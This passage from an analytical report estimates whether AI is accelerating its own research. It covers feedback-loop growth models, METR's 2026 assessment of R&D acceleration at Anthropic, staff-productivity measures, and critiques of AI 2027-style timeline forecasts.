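with ρ = 1 − 1/σ as before, although σ now describes substitution between tasks. Tadepalli assumes that it is below 1. If AI can do more tasks than its workforce can cover well, people help with those tasks too, and output is simply L + X. Here are some results with σ at 0.5, compared with the output of the human workforce alone:

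| AI workforce | AI can do 80% of tasks | AI can do 98% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human workforce | 9.6 times | 11 times |
| 1,000 times the human workforce | 25 times | 735 times |

Large gains require both a larger AI workforce and AI that can do more of the tasks. In the left-hand column, a larger workforce helps little because people still have to do 20% of the tasks. Moving along the top row also helps little, because the same small AI workforce is spread over more tasks.

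Output can't exceed L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), however large X becomes. At σ = 0, this is the bound from the start of the section: if AI can do 80% of the tasks, research goes at most five times faster. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 25 times, because plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. A human share fixed at 20% would stop an explosion, but the limit rises whenever AI learns new tasks, so a share that shrinks quickly enough might not stop one.

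To complete the loop, Tadepalli assumes that as the general level of AI technology A rises, the AI workforce grows as A^η and the human-only share shrinks as A^(−μ). Research output then drives A through Jones's equation. This gives two rates of return:

- efficiency returns = λη / β
- capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The smaller of the two replaces r in the long-run growth exponent, so an explosion happens only if both are above 1.

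The efficiency returns are estimated at 1.07, as in the previous section. To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli needed to know how fast the human-only share is shrinking. No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so he used METR's time horizon, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He also assumed that the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−1.31). Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

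1. A doubling time of 131 days is a continuous growth rate of 1.93 per year.
2. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which is fixed in a software explosion. That leaves 0.89.
3. Multiplying by 1.31 gives 1.16, the yearly rate at which the human-only share shrinks.
4. With σ at 0.61, dividing by 1 − σ gives 2.98, the rate at which the limit on research output rises.
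5. Research input grows at a rate of 0.86, and 2.98 / 0.86 is about 3.5. Tadepalli's own figure is 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Returns | Baseline | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower returns in 80% of simulations. The speed of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

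The capability estimate is weaker than it looks. The 1.31 figure comes from only 15 tasks, which took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli included tasks as short as one hour, the figure fell to 0.52, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4.

AI may also improve more slowly at real research than on METR's benchmark. Tadepalli's formula gives capability returns of about 3 using the rough five-month doubling time for OpenAI's agents at 50% success, but only 0.8 using the rough 19-month doubling time at 80% success. If research needs 80% reliability, human work could be the tighter constraint. Task length may not be the only obstacle either, since METR found in November that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement.

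The model's largest omission is compute for training and experiments. All the compute in it runs AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop. Adding that constraint could only make an explosion less likely. But the model may also understate the chance of an explosion, because it treats an AI with better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker on the tasks that use that judgement, although better judgement might improve the whole research programme. The model also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks.

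### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid modelling each task. They ask how much a more capable AI increases research effort, whatever the reason, and multiply three numbers:

loop strength = returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of log efficiency

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is above 1: the returns to research, the ECI points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, and the proportional increase in research effort per ECI point. The returns to research are set at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. Based on Epoch AI's data, the ECI rises by an estimated 6.5 points per unit of log efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The effect of one ECI point on research effort is the missing number,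 and it must be above 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, for the product to exceed 1.

For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the earlier model hadn't clearly shown that AI made staff more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration.

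They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It is also a measure of staff uplift, whereas the formula needs the increase in total research effort, which includes experiments. On the other hand, they cite a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise the returns to research from 1 to 2.1. These changes have a large effect:

| Assumptions | Loop strength |
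|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year; uplift applies to all research effort | 0.56 |
| Efficiency improves tenfold each year | 1.18 |
| Uplift applies only to labour, a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Both changes | 0.39 |

The second row is above the threshold only because it assumes staff uplift applies to all of research. The last row is more realistic if the middle case of substitution is about right. It supports the conclusion that the loop was still too weak, though none of these figures is precise.

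Cunningham and colleagues also say that the loops appear to be "strengthening". Their 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have added much more than the early ones. If uplift rose from two times to four times over the last four points, for instance, each of those points added 19%. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

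A loop that passes the threshold might stay above it only briefly. Suppose an AI system depends on two algorithms, each using half of its compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that algorithm ten times as efficient makes the whole system 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make the system more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect short spurts of growth like this, because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than others. The spurts could also be limited to some skills, so that AI rapidly gets better at optimising code while skills that depend on scarce data improve at the old pace.

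More capable AI brings in more revenue, which can relax some of these limits by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave this wider loop out of their calculation because it works more slowly. It can also meet political resistance. They report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Loops too weak to sustain themselves

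*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the strength of the feedback loop with a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. This number is the gain in research productivity from better AI, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, at a pace limited by the generation time. If it is below 1, the effects of an improvement fade, but the loop can still bring dates forward.

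Burtsev's example covers the period from 2026 to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI means broad competence across important tasks, and ASI is a much higher level on the same scale.

| Feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Briefly self-sustaining | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |

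Without feedback, Burtsev's model reaches AGI in 24 years and ASI in 96. The weak feedback loop brings AGI forward by 2.7 years and ASI by 22, even though it stays far from sustaining itself. ASI moves more because feedback has longer to accumulate. The size of the difference also depends on the assumption that research slows sharply near a ceiling, which is why the model puts 72 years between AGI and ASI without feedback. Burtsev chose the 24-year figure to fit surveys of experts, and no one has measured the strength of feedback in his model, so these results are illustrations, not forecasts.

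The same effect applies to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. If the other research inputs keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of constant strength m multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1 / (1 − m). Efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as without feedback at a strength of 0.56, and 1.2 times as fast at 0.19. In both cases, the doubling time would settle at a new constant value.

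Feedback between companies can add to the loop inside each one. Suppose two companies each have an internal loop with a strength of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but in Burtsev's model their combined strength is 1.1. Someone who measures only one company could therefore miss a self-sustaining loop across the industry.

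## Testing for self-improvement in current data

If AI is speeding up its own development enough to change a forecast, the doubling time should keep shrinking, growth in training compute, staff and experiments should be too slow to explain the change, and some of the extra progress should be traceable to work that AI did. All of this evidence is needed because a new training method can shorten the doubling time without help from AI, as probably happened in 2024, and AI can write most of a company's code without making its next model arrive sooner.

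Outsiders can track the doubling time from public benchmark scores, but companies keep the inputs and AI's contribution mostly secret. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic let METR look at both.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw results for three unreleased models, which, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, finished training between July and October.

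The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence it could not publish, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

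METR had not expected this result. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, explains why: returns diminish and progress depends on compute, so a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in some other input. Most of the METR staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data, although some disagreement remains. Because they were sceptical at first, their conclusion deserves a little more weight than the same conclusion from people who had predicted it.

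The size of the speed-up depends heavily on which models go into the comparison.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's estimate without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Full range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |

The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The range in the bottom row is wider than the 95% interval because the interval covers only the noise within a single method of analysis. A value of 1.1 would mean there was hardly any acceleration to explain.

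The estimate depends more on which companies' models it includes than on whether it includes the newest unreleased models. Leaving out those unreleased models lowers it from 1.9 to 1.7, while adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that the acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are counted.

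Public data support the same conclusion, since neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizon had clearly begun to rise faster again by autumn 2026. A fixed delay between training and release would shift the public trend later without changing its slope. An industry-wide acceleration that began in October 2025 should therefore have appeared in public scores by summer 2026, unless companies had started delaying releases for longer.

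METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make part of the recent rise illusory. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own record the better guide. The gap may also exist because Anthropic was catching up, since a company that starts behind its rivals and then overtakes them improves faster than the industry as a whole, even if the frontier advances at a constant rate.

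The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, as METR acknowledges. If AECI grew by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 since, the speed-up is 1.9 times. But if the company's normal pace was 18 points, the speed-up is 1.6 times. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of the index's benchmarks, so differences between the newest models depend on a small number of hard questions.

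### One change of slope

If AECI growth rises from 15 points a year to 28.5 and stays there, the chart shows a steeper straight line. The doubling time of the time horizon drops from 100 days to 53, by the earlier conversion from ECI points, and then stays constant. A forecaster could keep using the fixed-doubling model with the new doubling time.

Compounding would require the rate to keep rising. Consider two hypothetical paths that both gain 28.5 points in the first year. On one, the rate jumps to 28.5 points a year in October 2025 and stays there. On the other, it climbs steadily from 15 points a year in October 2025 to 42 in October 2026, and continues to climb.

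| Months since October 2025 | Points gained at the old rate | One jump in the rate | Rate that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.5 | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 15 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 42.8 | 52.9 |
| 24 | 30 | 57 | 84 |

METR's data stop at month 12, and until then the fixed-doubling and self-improvement paths are never more than about 3.4 points apart. That gap is less than one doubling of the time horizon, and noise from a few models could easily hide it. The paths would be 10 points apart by April 2027 and 27 points apart by October 2027. Another six to twelve months of scores should therefore be enough to distinguish them, which refitting the existing scores cannot do.

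More models from the same period would be of limited help. In its own test for acceleration, Epoch AI warned that releasing models more often can make progress look faster, because the chart then records each gain sooner. It therefore repeated its analysis using the best score available on each day, including days between releases. It also compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to much faster growth, rather than checking only whether the latest points were above the old line. The same approach would suit AECI once there is a second year of data.

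METR's report contains one hint of compounding, which is evidence that some growth rates have recently risen further. METR lists this among the reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. The public version doesn't give enough detail to tell which rates rose or by how much.

The feedback loop could also be strengthening even if the total is steady. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's part has grown since. If the total has stayed near 1.9 while AI's part has grown, the other causes must have weakened, and growth would look like a single jump despite the stronger feedback.

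### How much of the extra progress comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because growth in compute did not speed up. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up, but calls that figure substantially uncertain.

We can turn the guess into a research speed-up with a few assumptions. We assume that the old rate was 15 points a year, and that half of it came from growing compute and half from better software. That split is close to the estimates in earlier sections.

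| Source of growth | Points a year before October 2025 | Points a year since |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Software, without the extra help from AI | 7.5 | 10.2 |
| Software, added by AI | – | 10.8 |
| Total | 15 | 28.5 |

1. The total rose by 13.5 points, and 80% of that is 10.8.
2. Without the extra help from AI, growth would be 28.5 − 10.8 = 17.7 points a year.
3. The research speed-up is therefore 28.5 / 17.7, or 1.6 times.
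4. For software alone it is 21 / 10.2, or about 2.1 times.

The answer is sensitive to both of METR's figures. AI's research speed-up would be 1.3 times if the acceleration were 1.4 times instead of 1.9, or if it were 1.9 but AI caused only half of it. If the acceleration were 3 times and AI caused 80% of it, the speed-up would be 2.1.

Even a speed-up caused entirely by AI need not lead to faster and faster growth. By the last section's formula for a loop of constant strength, making software progress 2.1 times as fast requires a strength of only about 0.5, well below the threshold of 1. The formula applies to a loop that has had time to settle, and one year is probably too short for that, so 0.5 is only a rough guide. But it is close to Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 0.56, so their estimate is compatible with METR's result.

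The 80% figure is the weakest part of the argument. Ruling out training compute still leaves other inputs, including researchers, compute for experiments and data. Anthropic could afford much more of all of them because, according to Todd, its revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026. METR saw the headcount and much of the compute data, so it could allow for this, but readers cannot see how it did so.

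In interviews, staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it says it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

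### From faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

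Suppose the 12 is right anyway. In the middle case of substitution from the last section, with labour making up a third of research effort, effort rises with the cube root of staff uplift. If software progress rises in proportion to effort and supplies half of all growth without AI, staff uplift translates into capability like this:

| Staff uplift | Research effort | Growth in capability compared with no AI |
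|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.26 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 times | 1.59 times | 1.29 times |
| 12 times | 2.29 times | 1.64 times |

Most of the gain in staff productivity doesn't become faster model progress, because staff still wait for experiments to run and the part of progress that comes from larger training runs doesn't speed up at all. Staff can therefore feel 12 times as productive while models improve less than twice as fast. The last row matches the 1.6 from METR's guess, but that is partly luck, given how poor the polls are.

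People also mean different things by productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding definition: AI makes employees four times as productive if Anthropic would be just as happy to give it up in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The post says Anthropic's reported fourfold gain is very unlikely to meet that definition. Another outside assessment, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimates that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. By the table's arithmetic, even a speed-up of 1.6 times would make capability grow less than 10% faster.

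Doing a task faster may also add little value if the task was hardly worth doing. In a survey covering spring 2026, METR (2026) therefore asked one question about speed and three about the value of what people produced. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the 349 technical workers surveyed estimated a median change of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the question. METR doubts that the true effect is that large, because respondents have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately.

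### What happened when METR used a stopwatch

METR had good reason to distrust self-reports. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. As Willison describes, the developers supplied tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed AI was making them faster (METR, 2025).

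That trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much, but it does help with the baseline for Anthropic. If the AI of early 2025 gave skilled programmers so little help, it can't have contributed much to the pace of research before October 2025, so the growth rate before then is close to what it would have been without AI.

The follow-up, reported by METR (2026), gave these results:

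| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, some of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both follow-up intervals include zero effect, but METR still thinks AI probably sped the developers up. The experiment missed some of the people and tasks that benefit most. A developer who depends on AI has little reason to join a trial that forbids it half the time, or to submit a task that would be unpleasant without it. This problem gets worse as the tools improve, so a method that worked in early 2025 now gives little information.

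Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May, objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. METR's later findings at Anthropic fit that possibility fairly well.

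### Eight times as much code

Code output can be measured without asking staff for their opinion of AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer at the company merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a note by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, argues that one can still learn a lot from the number of lines of code. If each line is as good as before and the code is no more verbose, then under all the standard economic models he considers, coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

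Suppose coding accounts for 40% of a researcher's work, the rest is planning, reading and interpreting results, and we assume the middle case of substitution between the two. Eight times as much code then raises total output by a factor of 8^0.4, or 2.3. If code is of little use without more of the other work, people would produce eight times as much code only if the other work had sped up too, so total output would rise by a factor of more than 2.3.

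The assumption about quality is questionable. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same job, and people are more likely to produce code nobody needs when it takes little effort. If the eightfold rise is equivalent to only a fourfold rise in code of the old quality, the example gives 4^0.4, or 1.7, which is below Kwa's figure. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree. He also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

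If Kwa is right that uplift is just over two, capability would grow only about 13% faster, according to the earlier table. His argument is good evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers, but that much uplift would explain only a small part of a doubling in the pace of progress.

### A rising share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads while people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an error in the ratings could affect the whole series.

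Naam replied that month that the level of automation had risen but the rate of progress had not. His objection is right, because the share of work automated does not by itself determine how fast research goes. If Claude took as long to do its 26% of the work as the people it replaced, research would not speed up. If it did that share instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

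The public data available in September supported Naam. METR's study is now evidence against him, at least for Anthropic, although the figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests he may still be mostly right about the industry. The index of work that Claude leads is a poor way to decide between Naam and the study. METR heard that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people, and the index may leave out much of that assistance. Research could therefore speed up with little change in the index. The index could also rise because Claude took over work that had never slowed research down.

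Measuring discoveries avoids the problem of counting effort. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush at METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. Algorithms matter most for self-improvement, since a better one may make the next AI cheaper to train. More discoveries in cybersecurity or mathematics would show that AI is useful to researchers, but not that it speeds up its own development. Counting discoveries also gives minor and major improvements equal weight. In April, METR had tried a narrower approach with the NanoGPT speedrun, separating people's contributions from AI agents'. This makes it possible to trace what AI contributed, but only in one small contest.

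### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace of research by AI as an early warning. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further gains.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

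METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In November, METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said it looked as though Anthropic had crossed it.

By the figures above, whether the threshold of 2 has been reached depends on the measure. Anthropic's total progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI contributes a factor of 1.6 to total progress and 2.1 to software progress. The error margins on all three figures are much wider than their distance from 2. A threshold of this kind is more useful as a reason to prepare early than as an event anyone could date.

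Readers cannot do much to narrow those margins, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. That concern is reasonable, though withholding the evidence also benefits Anthropic commercially, as he acknowledges.

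METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also concedes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. A second team with the same access would therefore be desirable, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

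According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would help most in telling a single jump from compounding, because they could show whether software progress was still speeding up in the autumn of 2026. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". To help here, the analysis would have to give the rate of algorithmic progress for several successive periods, not just one average for the year.

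## Turning the models into research timelines

In most published timelines, the forecaster extends the trend in some measure of capability to a threshold, then moves the date earlier because AI is expected to help with the research along the way. The best-documented examples come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

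Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can easily be several years later than the most likely year, because a milestone can't arrive before today but might take decades.

### The trend and the loop in AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and is efficient enough for the company to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5% of its compute. The definition doesn't require the AI to choose which experiments to run.

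The simpler method extends METR's time horizon trend. It starts in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

The forecasters disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic said 1.5 months of work. Lifland said 10 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and METR timed people who were not top experts. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. With the central doubling time, the horizon reaches these thresholds on the following dates:

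| Required 80% horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| 1,200 years | November 2033 | August 2028 |

Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

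The last step adds the feedback loop, in which AIs speed up AI research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. They attributed half of all progress to algorithms and half to compute, so Lifland's estimate makes overall progress 0.5 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 4.75 times as fast. Weaker AIs help less, so the algorithmic multiplier rises towards 8.5 as AIs approach the level of a superhuman coder. An error in the code made it rise too early. Halfway to that level, it was 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87, so overall progress ran at twice the normal pace instead of 1.4 times. The error moved the model's median by about nine months.

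Lifland put more weight on another method, which starts when AI reaches roughly the best human score on METR's RE-Bench, expected in 2026. It then adds up the remaining gaps, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Here are his medians beside those of two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch:

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
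| Large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Speed and low cost | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected AI to reach month-long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but its median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 in his version of the model. FutureSearch's forecasters thought AI would take much longer to learn to work in large codebases without clear feedback. Someone could therefore accept METR's trend and still forecast a date four years later.

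### titotal's critique of the curve

The computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out the equation behind the 10% rule. Let T be the first doubling time and α the fraction by which each doubling shrinks. Adding up the intervals gives the horizon after t months:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T)^(−m), where m = log 2 / −log(1 − α)

With α = 0.1 and T = 4.5 months, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6). This is the hyperbolic curve that solves dA/dt = kA^p when p is 1.15. It reaches infinity after T/α = 45 months, in December 2028.

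Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects that date. titotal points out that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would still pass a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. This is why raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 delays the date by only four months in the right-hand column of the first table. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

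A curve can be useful before the point where it becomes absurd, so titotal also examined the reasons for choosing this one. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the later step would take about 60% as long as the earlier one, but they offered no measurement to support that figure. titotal suspects that the later step is harder for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of week-long ones. The faster growth since 2024 is also weak evidence for the curve, since a single increase in the growth rate would explain it as well as continual acceleration.

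Lifland and Kokotajlo corrected several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They also withdrew an argument that companies' shorter delays before release indicated superexponential growth. Shorter delays make the public trend look steeper than the real one, so the delays should have lowered the estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that a forecast has to include important effects even without good data on them. Without the built-in shrinkage in doubling times, they said, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would fall a lot but stay above 10%, because AI would still speed up the research.

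The critique is right that no data could have singled out 10%. But assuming a constant doubling time also means choosing a value for α, in this case zero, and the argument from long tasks gives some reason to doubt that value. *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* similarly objects that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places. A forecaster should probably use a range of values that includes zero.

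Lifland had already moved in that direction in May 2025, after feedback from a reader, Peter Johnson. He made α uncertain and let the chance of shrinkage rise with the horizon. He also modelled diminishing returns to research more carefully, which alone added 13 months. In all, the median of the trend-based method went from August 2027 to February 2029.

There is now some evidence that α depends on the kind of work. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AIs can keep testing and repairing their own work on software tasks whose results are easy to check, so their horizons on those tasks are probably already growing superexponentially. On many other tasks, poor judgement and unnoticed mistakes still hold them back. Code is often easy to check, but decisions about what to research rarely are.

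### The AI Futures Model and its 2026 updates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced both methods with one simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. It estimates when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its dates for full coding automation were three to five years later than the earlier ones, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before then.

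The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. When a reader set the horizon to grow exponentially with effective compute, the automated coder didn't arrive until 2042 in the model.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's doubling times had turned out shorter, and the update also cut the required horizon from three years to one. That cut removes log2(3), or about 1.6, doublings. At four months per doubling, about six of the 18 months by which Kokotajlo's median moved came from a new opinion about the required horizon, not from faster progress.

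By August 2026 AI Futures Project had decided that the horizon was a poor way to set the target at all, since perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It preferred coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates give this calculation:

1. Engineers work at 2 times their unaided speed, which is 1 above no help.
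2. An automated coder corresponds to 20 times, which is 19 above no help.
3. That is log2(19), or 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months each, they take 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

If uplift is only 1.2 times, the upper end of the range Kokotajlo took from METR's study of developers, the date is May 2029. If uplift is 2 times but its excess over 1 doubles every 3.5 months, the date is November 2027. The 3.5 months comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model. Those surveys aren't really comparable, because one figure is the median answer among people chosen for heavy use of Claude Code and the other is a geometric mean.

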